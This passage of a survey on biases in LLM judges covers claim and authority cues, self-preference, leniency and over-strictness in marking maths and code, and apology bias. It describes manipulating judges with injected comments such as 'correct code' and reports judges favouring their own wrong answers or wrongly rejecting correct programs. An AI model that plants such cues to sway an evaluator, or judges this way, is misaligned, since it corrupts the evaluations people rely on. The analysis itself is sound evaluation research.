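Their accuracy figures can also be used to calculate the win-rate shift, which the table gives in percentage points for both open judges, averaged over the two orders. The last three claims concern tone and presentation.

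| Claim about the first answer | Qwen3-4B: generation | Repair | Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: generation | Repair | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined revision | +10 | +11 | 0 | +27 | +25 | +25 |
| Follows an expert handbook | +4 | +6 | −2 | +19 | +19 | +19 |
| Written by a well-known model | +1 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +6 | 0 |
| In a style that 90% of developers preferred | −3 | −5 | −9 | −3 | +1 | −12 |
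| Confident tone | +9 | +8 | +9 | +34 | +31 | +26 |
| Long and detailed | −7 | −3 | −12 | −29 | −14 | −37 |
| Rich formatting and trivia | −4 | −4 | −13 | −6 | −1 | −16 |

As with short answers, the claim of revision is one of the strongest favorable cues, except with Qwen3-4B in test writing, and the claim of popularity mostly backfires. These results match even though the judges, the wording and the form of the verdict all differ. The causes may not be the same, however. Zhao and colleagues' popularity claim is that developers preferred the style, which a judge assessing whether a program works could reasonably treat as irrelevant or even suspicious.

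Claims of authority seem to affect judges much more in code than in short answers, but the two cues are very different. The cue in short answers is an invented reference at the end, which is easy to ignore. The cue in code is a note about the handbook that comments on the solution itself and describes the other answer's approach as unconventional. The difference may therefore come from the wording rather than from code. The effect of origin varies even within programming, where it is small and positive in code generation and repair but absent or negative in test writing.

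Many judges prefer longer answers, but telling a judge that an answer is long can have the opposite effect. Both Qwen models chose an answer less often when a note described it as long and detailed, although its length hadn't changed. Several judges in Soumik's chat experiment, by contrast, preferred answers that were actually longer. The judges were different, but clearly a test that only describes a feature can't replace one that adds it. The same caution applies to misleading comments inside a program, which can affect whether a judge accepts faulty code.

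Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts shift much more than Qwen3-4B's, partly because Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is barely better than chance at finding the right program. The model with g and b can adjust for this. In code generation, it estimates the advantage from the claim of revision at 0.83 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.28 for Qwen3-4B, so the weaker judge is more easily influenced even after adjusting for accuracy. The figures for Qwen3-4B need some caution because it returned a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

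Zhao and colleagues also report results for an unspecified version of GPT, but only with the right answer first and the note attached to it. In test writing, its accuracy fell from 77.46% without a note to 62.51% when the note named a well-known model as the writer, and to 60.96% when the note mentioned formatting and trivia. They attribute the 62.51% figure to the trivia note in their introduction, but to the model's name in their detailed results.

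The GPT results have a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven claims on three tasks, and in all 33 cases they report the same change in GPT's overall accuracy, to two decimal places, as for Qwen3-4B with the right answer first. For example, both judges show a drop of 14.95 points for the well-known model's name. Separate measurements of two such different models are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the GPT figures cannot count as independent evidence that a stronger judge has these biases. The results for the two small Qwen models do not depend on the GPT figures.

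Claims can also make an unreliable judge look dependable. When Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder-3B twice on the same test-writing pairs without a claim, it gave the same verdict only 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With the claim of revision, it did so 78.4% of the time. The judge was more consistent because it kept choosing the answer with the claim, and when that answer was wrong, the judge was right only 13.4% of the time.

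## Preference for answers by the judge itself or by stronger models

A judge shows self-preference if it favors its own answers more than their quality warrants. Three other tendencies can look like self-preference. A judge may favor answers from its model family, for example when one Qwen model judges another. It may favor any answer labeled with its own name, even if another model wrote it, which is a response to claimed origin like those in the previous section. It may also favor more capable models' answers, even when those answers are wrong.

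Suppose Qwen2.5-72B compares its solution to a problem with one by the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B and picks its own. It may favor its own writing, the style of the Qwen family, or the polish of a strong model, or its solution may be right. Hiding the models' names, as all the self-preference experiments below do, rules out an effect of labels. To rule out the other explanations, an experimenter has to replace the judge's answer with a comparable one by another model and see whether the verdict changes.

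### Why an answer key helps

When a language model judges answers in mathematics or code, known solutions and unit tests can show whether its preference for its own answers is justified. Human votes can't show this for chat responses because voters disagree too often.

Take an invented judge that compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, where exactly one of the two answers is right each time:

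| | Pairs | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's answer is right | 70 | 63 |
| Judge's answer is wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Without an answer key, a researcher would see only that the judge picked its own answer 78 times. With the key, the researcher can also see that 63 of those choices (81%) were deserved and 15 were not. The judge also missed 7 wins it deserved, which leaves a net excess of 8 points in its own favor. When its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer half the time.

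The judge could be unfair even if its net excess were zero. If it had missed 15 of its own right answers instead of 7, the two kinds of error would have canceled out, but it would still have chosen the same number of its own wrong answers.

### Mathematics, factual questions and code

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of the same seven comparison models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and MBPP+ (programming tasks with tests). Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

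They call it harmful self-preference when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. They measure it as a share of the pairs in which the judge's answer was the wrong one, which is 15 out of 30 in the example. The table gives this rate and the share of the judge's votes for itself that were deserved, both as percentages averaged over the seven rivals.

| Judge | Mathematics: deserved | Harmful | Facts: deserved | Harmful | Code: deserved | Harmful |
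|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3 | 86.2 | 84.1 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6 | 34.3 | 88.8 | 73.4 | 81.0 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 46.9 | 86.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5 | 56.9 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 29.5 | 61.2 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Average of all eleven | 85.0 | 53.4 | 67.9 | 57.6 | 70.2 | 51.2 |

Qwen2.5-72B's two figures for mathematics are compatible. The model seldom misses a problem that a rival solves, so nearly all its votes for itself are deserved. When it does miss one, it usually still votes for its own wrong answer.

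The deserved share is a poor measure of fairness, though, because it depends on how strong the rival model is. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were right 93% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B but 45% of the time against GPT-4o. Even a judge that always voted for itself would have a high deserved share against weak rivals.

The same problem affects the finding that models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging answers. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in code. But every pair contained one of the judge's own answers, so a strong model could score well as a judge just by choosing its own answer.

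Average harmful self-preference was similar in the three subjects. It tended to be higher for more capable models in mathematics and on factual questions, but this trend was weak in code. The 86.2% figure for Qwen2.5-72B is uncertain. The model chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the rivals and about half the time against the other two. The average counts each rival equally, regardless of how few pairs it supplied. A later rerun of the experiment included only 20 of this model's wrong answers in mathematics.

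Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested whether judges do better if they reason before giving a verdict. Five of the judges answered first directly and then with step-by-step reasoning. For long reasoning, the researchers used related models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table shows the average rate of harmful self-preference.

| Subject | No reasoning | Step by step | Long reasoning |
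|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual questions | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Code | 52% | 32% | 11% |

Reasoning helped least with factual questions. A judge can redo a calculation or trace a program line by line, but it cannot easily work out a fact it doesn't know. The long-reasoning judges also used fewer reasoning tokens on factual questions, about 480, compared with 980 in mathematics and 1,350 in code. The last column does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because these judges were different models and wrote their own answers to the questions.

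### Open-ended answers

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied general requests, translation and truthfulness. They used a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) instead of an answer key. Their score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those same answers, which corresponds to the net excess of 8 points in the example. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs, so it is a much weaker standard than an answer key.

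The panel's verdicts can still change the conclusion. On general requests, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, but the panel gave it 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated itself. A comparison with Llama's verdicts alone, which gave Qwen only 50.0%, would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

Small judges seemed far more biased than large ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself a win rate 41.7 points above the panel's, compared with 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. This appears to contradict the finding that harmful self-preference rises with ability, but guessing could account for much of the difference. A tiny model that should win 8% of comparisons but chooses at random will give itself a 50% win rate, an excess of 42 points, even if it has no preference for its own answers.

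Reasoning models were not clearly less biased on general requests. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave itself a win rate 4.8 points higher than the panel gave it, compared with 2.6 points for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. The gap for QwQ-32B was only 0.6 points, but the panel had already given it a win rate of 92.4%, which left little room for a higher one. With 500 questions per comparison, differences this small may be due to chance.

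Putting both answers into the same style reduced the excess. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two Llama models in an "attractive" style, the smaller model's excess fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference. However, rewriting may also have brought the two answers closer in quality, which alone would reduce the excess of a weak judge that guesses.

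### Would the judge accept another model's wrong answer?

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most measured self-preference has little to do with who wrote the answer. A judge's own wrong answers come from questions that are hard for it, and on those questions it may accept a wrong answer from any model. To test this, they replaced the judge's losing answer with one by another model that had also lost to the same rival answer. A judge that favors its own work should choose its own losing answer more often than the substitute.

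In the invented example, the judge picked its own wrong answer in 15 of 30 pairs. If it picks the other model's wrong answer in 13 of the same 30, then 13 of the 15 errors (87%) are unrelated to authorship, and self-preference accounts for the remaining 2 pairs in 30, or about 7 percentage points. If it had picked the other model's answer 15 times, there would be no sign of self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 pairs from reruns of four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. They used the probability that the judge assigned to each answer, averaged over both answer orders, instead of counting verdicts. They attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. The table shows their results averaged by task.

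| Task | Judges | Picks its own losing answer | Picks another model's losing answer | Surplus, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 11 | 39.4% | 37.4% | +2.0 |
| Factual questions (MMLU) | 11 | 49.1% | 42.2% | +6.9 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 11 | 32.7% | 28.3% | +4.4 |
| General requests | 8 | 38.4% | 31.8% | +6.6 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2% | 27.5% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35.0% | 23.9% | +11.0 |
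| Reading comprehension | 3 | 32.9% | 35.5% | −2.5 |
| News summaries | 2 | 48.3% | 69.0% | −20.7 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had looked very biased on general requests, gave its own losing answers a probability of 49.8% and other models' losing answers 50.0%, about what random guessing would produce.

The same eleven judges judged answers in mathematics, factual questions and code, so those three rows are comparable. The average surplus is small in all three and largest on factual questions, but some judges have a substantial bias. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus is 20 points in mathematics, 19 on factual questions and 10 in code. Llama-3.3-70B has a surplus of 23 points on factual questions and 9 in code but none in mathematics.

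The control also changes which judges look most biased. In code, Qwen2.5-3B chose its own wrong programs half the time, but it chose other models' wrong programs just as often. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong programs only 26% of the time, yet it had the largest surplus of the eleven judges.

The 89.6% figure hides much of this variation. It matches the average percentage reduction over the 50 combinations of judge and task outside news summaries. The reduction exceeds 100% when a judge prefers other models' losing answers to its own, so these judges partly offset those that favor themselves in the average. On MATH-500, seven of the eleven judges had a negative surplus, though the paper's text gives the number as five.

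The control also removes errors that a judge makes confidently, so "uncertainty" may be the wrong word for what it removes. A judge that is wrongly certain the answer to a problem is 12 will accept any solution that ends in 12, whoever wrote it, so its errors cancel out in the comparison just as a guesser's do. Roytburg and colleagues point out that judges were about equally unsure of their verdicts on their own answers and on the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85, but that would also be true of a judge that was equally confident in both.

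The substitutes also sometimes differ in quality from the judge's own answers. In the news task, both summaries lost to the same third summary, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. If they were better than GPT-4's own, the judge was right to prefer them, and its surplus of about −20 points is little evidence of bias. This matters less in mathematics and code, where both answers are wrong by the same test.

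When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the control with step-by-step reasoning, the average surplus across the five judges they tested rose from 2.1 to 8.5 points in mathematics but fell from 12.8 to 2.7 on factual questions and from 4.8 to 2.1 in code. In the results of Chen, Wei and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning had helped least with factual questions. The results with and without reasoning contain very different numbers of wrong answers, such as 148 and 29 for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, so some of the change may come from differences in the questions.

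### Siding with the stronger model

A judge with no preference for its own answers may still favor answers from some models over others. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this using school word problems, multiple-choice problems and competition problems in mathematics. The judges saw two solutions and decided whether both, one or neither was correct.

When only one of the two solutions was correct, the judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if the model that did better on that set of problems had written it, but was often below 20% if the weaker model had. Across pairs of models, accuracy correlated strongly with how much more capable the model that wrote the correct solution was than the other model (r² above 0.78).

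This tendency helps a judge rank models but not choose individual answers. The large judges consistently picked the better model more often than the weaker one. But the answers that Llama 3.1 70B chose from two models were on average only 0.3 points more accurate than the better model's own, and those that Qwen2.5 14B chose were 0.9 points more accurate. On average, the judge's choice was no better than a majority vote among the two models' answers and the judge's own solution.

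Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges respond to the writing as well as the reasoning. They tested this by training simple classifiers to predict four judges' verdicts from the solutions' vocabulary or from sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. The classifiers predicted about 70% to 75% of verdicts correctly.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems. If one verdict is much more common than the others, a classifier can do well by always predicting it. Style can also reveal which model wrote a solution, and stronger models are right more often, so a classifier could predict verdicts from style even if the judge considered only the mathematics.

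Shared mistakes could also explain why judges prefer stronger models' answers. Problems that a weak model solves and a strong one misses are unusual, and a capable judge may make the same mistake on them as the strong model and therefore prefer the wrong solution. The accuracy of code judges also depends on which model wrote the programs, but that finding comes from comparing separate sets of pairs, so it does not show a preference for the stronger author.

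### Familiar wording as a cause

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favor text that is familiar to them. They measure familiarity by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

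A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of one twentieth. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it gave a high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written them.

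If this account is right, a judge can favor its own answers without recognizing them. It should also favor answers from models that write similarly, including those in its own family. Any effect of labels would need a separate explanation, since adding a name to an answer barely changes how familiar the rest of the text is.

Some of the other experiments fit this account. Rewriting answers in a common style should make the judge's own answer less familiar, and it reduced the excess that Chen, Wang and colleagues measured. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their control using only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, factual questions and code, Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. Belief in the final answer cannot explain this preference, because both versions gave the same answer.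 The judges must have preferred something in the wording or the reasoning, though the substitutes' reasoning may have been worse.

The evidence on model families fits less well. If judges strongly favored answers from models in their own family, removing those answers from the substitutes should have increased the surplus. Roytburg and colleagues found that removing them made little difference on average.

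The link with perplexity is also only a correlation. Clear, conventional answers tend to be predictable, and a judge may prefer them for their clarity rather than their low perplexity. Comparing judges with human evaluators partly controls for this, since people can reward clarity too, but they may give it less weight than the judges do. A more direct test would change an answer's perplexity for one judge but not another, keep its content the same, and check whether only the first judge's verdict changed.

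## Leniency and excess strictness when marking mathematics and code

A judge that marks single answers right or wrong is lenient if it tends to accept wrong answers, and too strict if it tends to reject right ones. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A poor judge can have a high rate of both errors.

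Accuracy alone does not show which way a judge leans. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 48 | 32 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 32 | 48 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Answers that pass | 66 | 34 |

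Both judges are 80% accurate, but one marks 66% of the model's answers correct and the other marks 34% correct. Using more questions would not fix this, because the errors do not average out.

Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The share that passes is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a. The judge therefore multiplies the true difference between two models by 1 − r − a, which is 0.6 for both judges here. A model that is correct 70% of the time would score 78% with the lenient judge and 46% with the strict one. Both scores are 12 points above the first model's, while the true difference is 20 points. The models stay in the same order if the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers.

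Leniency and excess strictness are easiest to detect in mathematics and code, where a known solution or a set of tests shows whether an answer should have passed. For chat, the judge can only be compared with human opinion. Pairwise judging hides leniency completely, because the judge only has to say which answer is better, even if it considers both wrong.

### An early estimate of leniency

Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) estimated judges' leniency on trivia questions. Nine models answered 400 questions, and the judges compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and marked it "correct" or "incorrect". The marking left little room for dispute, since human markers almost always agreed.

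In their model, a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, whether or not the answer is right. Then a = (1 − P_c)P₊ and r = (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊), so P₊ = a/(a + r). P₊ is 90% for the lenient judge in the example, 10% for the strict one, and 50% for a judge with no leaning.

Seven of the eight judges with published estimates were lenient, with P₊ ranging from 69% for GPT-4 Turbo to 99% for Llama-2-70B. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, at 19%. Much of the leniency may come from accepting incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that gave just part of what was required, such as a list of Tudor monarchs without their numbers.

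Thakur and colleagues also report that the judges closest to human markers tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances. This is compatible with their finding of leniency if most of the answers were right. The estimates for GPT-4 Turbo imply that it accepted about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones, so its false rejections would outnumber its false acceptances if more than 69% of the answers were right.

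Judges sometimes accept even answers with no content, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

### University mathematics

A judge of mathematics often has to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. In one calculus problem from U-MATH, the reference answer to an integral contains powers of the cotangent, and a model's answer contains powers of the cosecant. The two differ only by a constant of 1/126, which does not matter in an indefinite integral, but a judge that compares their appearance will reject the model's correct answer.

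Chernyshev and colleagues test judges with μ-MATH, a part of their benchmark. They chose its problems because the answers were hard to assess, so judges should make fewer errors on ordinary coursework. Each judge saw the problem, the reference answer and a solution by Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a judge failed to reach a verdict, that counted as an error.

The main measure is the macro F1 score. For right answers, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of accepted answers that are right and R is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The macro score averages this with the F1 for wrong answers. The table gives the scores of nine of the twenty judges, along with error rates calculated from the published results.

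| Judge | Macro F1 | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 90.1% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89.6% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.3% | 7.8% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 80.2% | 29.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.5% | 15.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.6% | 25.8% | 22.9% |
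| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.8% | 10.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 74.0% | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Math-72B behaved like the two judges in the invented example. Their F1 scores are less than a point apart, but Claude rejected over a third of the correct answers, while Qwen accepted a third of the wrong ones. Among models without extended reasoning, proprietary models tended to be strict, and Qwen models tended to be lenient, especially those trained for mathematics.

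A model's ability to solve the problems does not explain this pattern well. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 69% of the text problems in U-MATH and Claude only 41%, yet they judged about equally well. Qwen2.5-72B solved fewer problems than Qwen2.5-Math-72B but judged slightly better, with almost no leaning toward leniency or strictness.

Reasoning models raised the best F1 score from 81.5% to 90.1%. The two best judges, o1 and o3-mini, were also well balanced between strictness and leniency, but among the other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 was strict and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was lenient. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well 2026 models mark mathematics.

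The choice of prompt mattered most for judges without extended reasoning and hardly changed the scores of the reasoning models. One prompt told the judge to think step by step, while the other told it to extract the answer, transform it as needed, compare it with the reference and then decide. The explicit steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score from 69.8% to 81.5% and Claude's from 68.1% to 74.8%, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 68.2% to 61.0%, because the Llama models more often failed to reach a verdict.

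Judges' F1 scores also depended on which model had written the solution. They were generally highest on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four writers, and lowest on those by Qwen2.5-72B. For example, o1 scored 94.4% on Llama's solutions and 86.1% on Qwen's. Chernyshev and colleagues saw no noticeable tendency for judges to treat their own solutions differently. A judge whose error rates differ between models may rank them in the wrong order. The F1 scores do not show whether judges passed Qwen's solutions too often or too rarely, so it is unclear whether any distortion would raise or lower Qwen's ranking.

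### Changes that leave a program's behavior the same

Code allows a direct test of leaning, because an experimenter can change how a program looks without changing what it does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did this with programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. It used 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one right and one wrong program per problem and all comments removed. Six judges read the task and one program, reasoned about it and called it correct or incorrect, without tests or a reference solution.

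The table averages the published results over all six judges and five languages. It shows how many percentage points each alteration added to the share of programs that the judges accepted.

| Alteration | Right programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| A comment reading "correct code" | +17.0 | +15.5 |
| A comment saying that an expert wrote the code | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | +1.9 | +4.9 |
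| An added function that the program never uses | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| A comment saying that a beginner wrote the code | −6.7 | −4.4 |
| Two or three comments misdescribing the task | −21.2 | −9.5 |

The comment "correct code" made the judges more lenient without making them better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. Comments that misdescribed the task made the judges stricter. Their acceptance rate fell less for wrong programs than for correct ones, but they had accepted only 23% of the wrong programs to begin with, so that rate had less room to fall.

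Saying that an expert had written the code had almost no effect on average, unlike the reference to an expert handbook that Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard placed in the judge's instructions. Saying that a beginner had written it had more effect, which matches the larger effect of unfavorable notes on short answers.

Judges accepted code more often when its variable names were random, even though such names make code harder for people to read. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python, single-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, but names of two or more random letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, unfamiliar names may make mistakes harder to trace, which would fit the larger rise in acceptance for wrong programs.

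Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect, but adding several did. With eight, Gemini accepted 89% of correct programs instead of 80%, and 53% of incorrect programs instead of 37%. The added functions made the programs about five to six times as long, so the increase could be a form of length bias.

The average size of the shifts was similar in all five languages, from 7.4 points in C++ to 8.0 in Python. Programming language therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of judge or alteration.

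### Larger judges were not safer

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger judges are not necessarily more robust and may sometimes be more vulnerable. The misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. The average shifts for Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B were 19.1 and 11.7 points.

The second part of the conclusion depends on measuring the drop in percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 21% of correct programs before the alteration, so its acceptance rate could not have fallen by more than 21 points. It fell to 5%, a loss of more than three quarters, while GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 62%, a loss of less than a third.

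The model with g and b offers a fairer comparison. It assumes that a judge accepts a program whenever its perceived quality, including random error, exceeds a threshold. Under this assumption, the misleading comments lowered the perceived quality of correct programs by 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations for all four judges. The judge's size made little difference on this measure.

Gemini became stricter when asked to write test cases and work through them before deciding. It could not run the code, so it only predicted the test results. It accepted 64% of unaltered correct programs, down from 80%, and 30% of incorrect ones, down from 37%. Misleading comments then had much less effect, but the comment "correct code" still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 percentage points and of incorrect ones by 7.

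### Correct code rejected

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) find that excess strictness is more common than leniency. They paired correct and faulty versions of Python functions from three benchmarks, covering more than 700 tasks, and asked five judges whether each function met its written requirement. The judges could not run tests.

Each judge received three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the results for MBPP, a benchmark of basic programming tasks.

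| Judge | False acceptance, verdict only | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 5.3% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |

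Four of the five judges rejected the most correct code when they also had to offer a fix, while Llama did so when it had to explain. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the longest prompt eliminated nearly all of the 19 false acceptances but sharply raised false rejections, from 184 to 451. For each additional faulty program it caught, GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 14 more correct ones.

Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompts encourage deeper auditing, which uncovers more apparent problems. This is doubtful because the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have informed the verdict. The longest prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that something was wrong with the code. The experiment therefore shows the effect of expecting to find fault rather than the effect of reasoning before a verdict.

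GPT-4o's explanations support this reading. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each judge's explanations matched its verdicts, and it found 61 contradictions in its own responses. In 93% of them, it had rejected the code and then explained why the code was right.

Most explanations gave a reason for the rejection. In 48% of 4,190 false rejections, judges alleged a general logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. They added a requirement that the task did not contain in another 14%, alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as using "less than" instead of "at most") in 13%, and misread the requirement in 12%. They rarely complained about style or speed. Some of the rejections may be defensible, because a written requirement can have several reasonable readings and the benchmark's solution may follow only one.

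To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the judge's proposed fix whenever a judge rejected a program. If the original passed the tests and the fix made no difference or broke it, they changed the verdict to accept. The average false rejection rate on MBPP fell from 69% to 29%, and no judge's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points on any benchmark. But the method uses the benchmark's own tests and new ones written by GPT-4o. The improvement may be smaller where good tests are missing, which is also where a judge of correctness is more useful.

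### How the prompt and task change a judge's leaning

GPT-4o was lenient with contest programs and strict with short Python functions. The table compares all four studies by applying the trivia study's estimate of leniency, a/(a + r), to their error rates. Figures above 50% indicate leniency, and figures below 50% indicate strictness. The column for contest programs averages results across the five languages, and the last column uses results from the verdict-only prompt.

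| Judge | Trivia | University mathematics | Contest programs | Short functions (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 46% | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 52% | 31% | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 32% | 75% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 22% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 22% | 16% | – |

Both Llama models were lenient when judging trivia but strict when judging code. This is probably because the trivia judges had a list of accepted answers, so an answer that resembles one on the list may pass too easily. A judge of code without a reference has to work out whether the program works, and may reject programs it cannot verify. Llama's figures for mathematics are harder to interpret because each failure to reach a verdict counts as an error, whether the answer was right or wrong, which pulls the estimate toward 50%.

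GPT-4o accepted 40% of the wrong programs in the contest study but under 4% of the faulty functions in the study of short functions. This difference needs an explanation other than access to a reference, since GPT-4o had none in either study. It was told to reason before its verdict in the contest study, but to answer yes or no immediately in the other. The wrong contest programs were also real attempts by people, whereas the faulty functions contained deliberately introduced errors, which may be easier to notice.

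A judge's bias toward leniency or strictness can change with the task even when the prompt stays the same. With the shortest prompt, Mistral Small accepted 5% of faulty programs on MBPP but 40% on QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms with small defects. It rejected 61% of correct programs on MBPP and 40% on QuixBugs, so it was too strict on MBPP but leaned neither way on QuixBugs.

Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can correct its pass rate by rearranging the earlier formula to p = (pass rate − a)/(1 − r − a). But the error rates have to be measured with the same prompt and on the same kind of answers. If Mistral Small passed 40% of a new set of programs, its MBPP error rates would imply that every program was right (the formula gives 103%), while its QuixBugs error rates would imply that none were.

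## Preference for refusals and apologies in safety judgments

A judge has apology bias if it treats the wording of a refusal as a sign that an answer is safe. For example, a chatbot asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real might apologize, write that it cannot respond, and then write the tweets anyway. A judge with apology bias is more likely to call this answer safe because of its opening. Moderation bias is the tendency to rate genuine refusals on ethical grounds more highly than human users do.

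A judge can favor refusals or apologies and still be good at recognizing refusals. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B decided whether each of 1,540 answers was a refusal. Both agreed closely with an expert annotator, with a kappa above 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.95 on English answers in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026). Ordinary refusals are easy to recognize because their wording matches their content, unlike a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

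### Adding an apology to an answer

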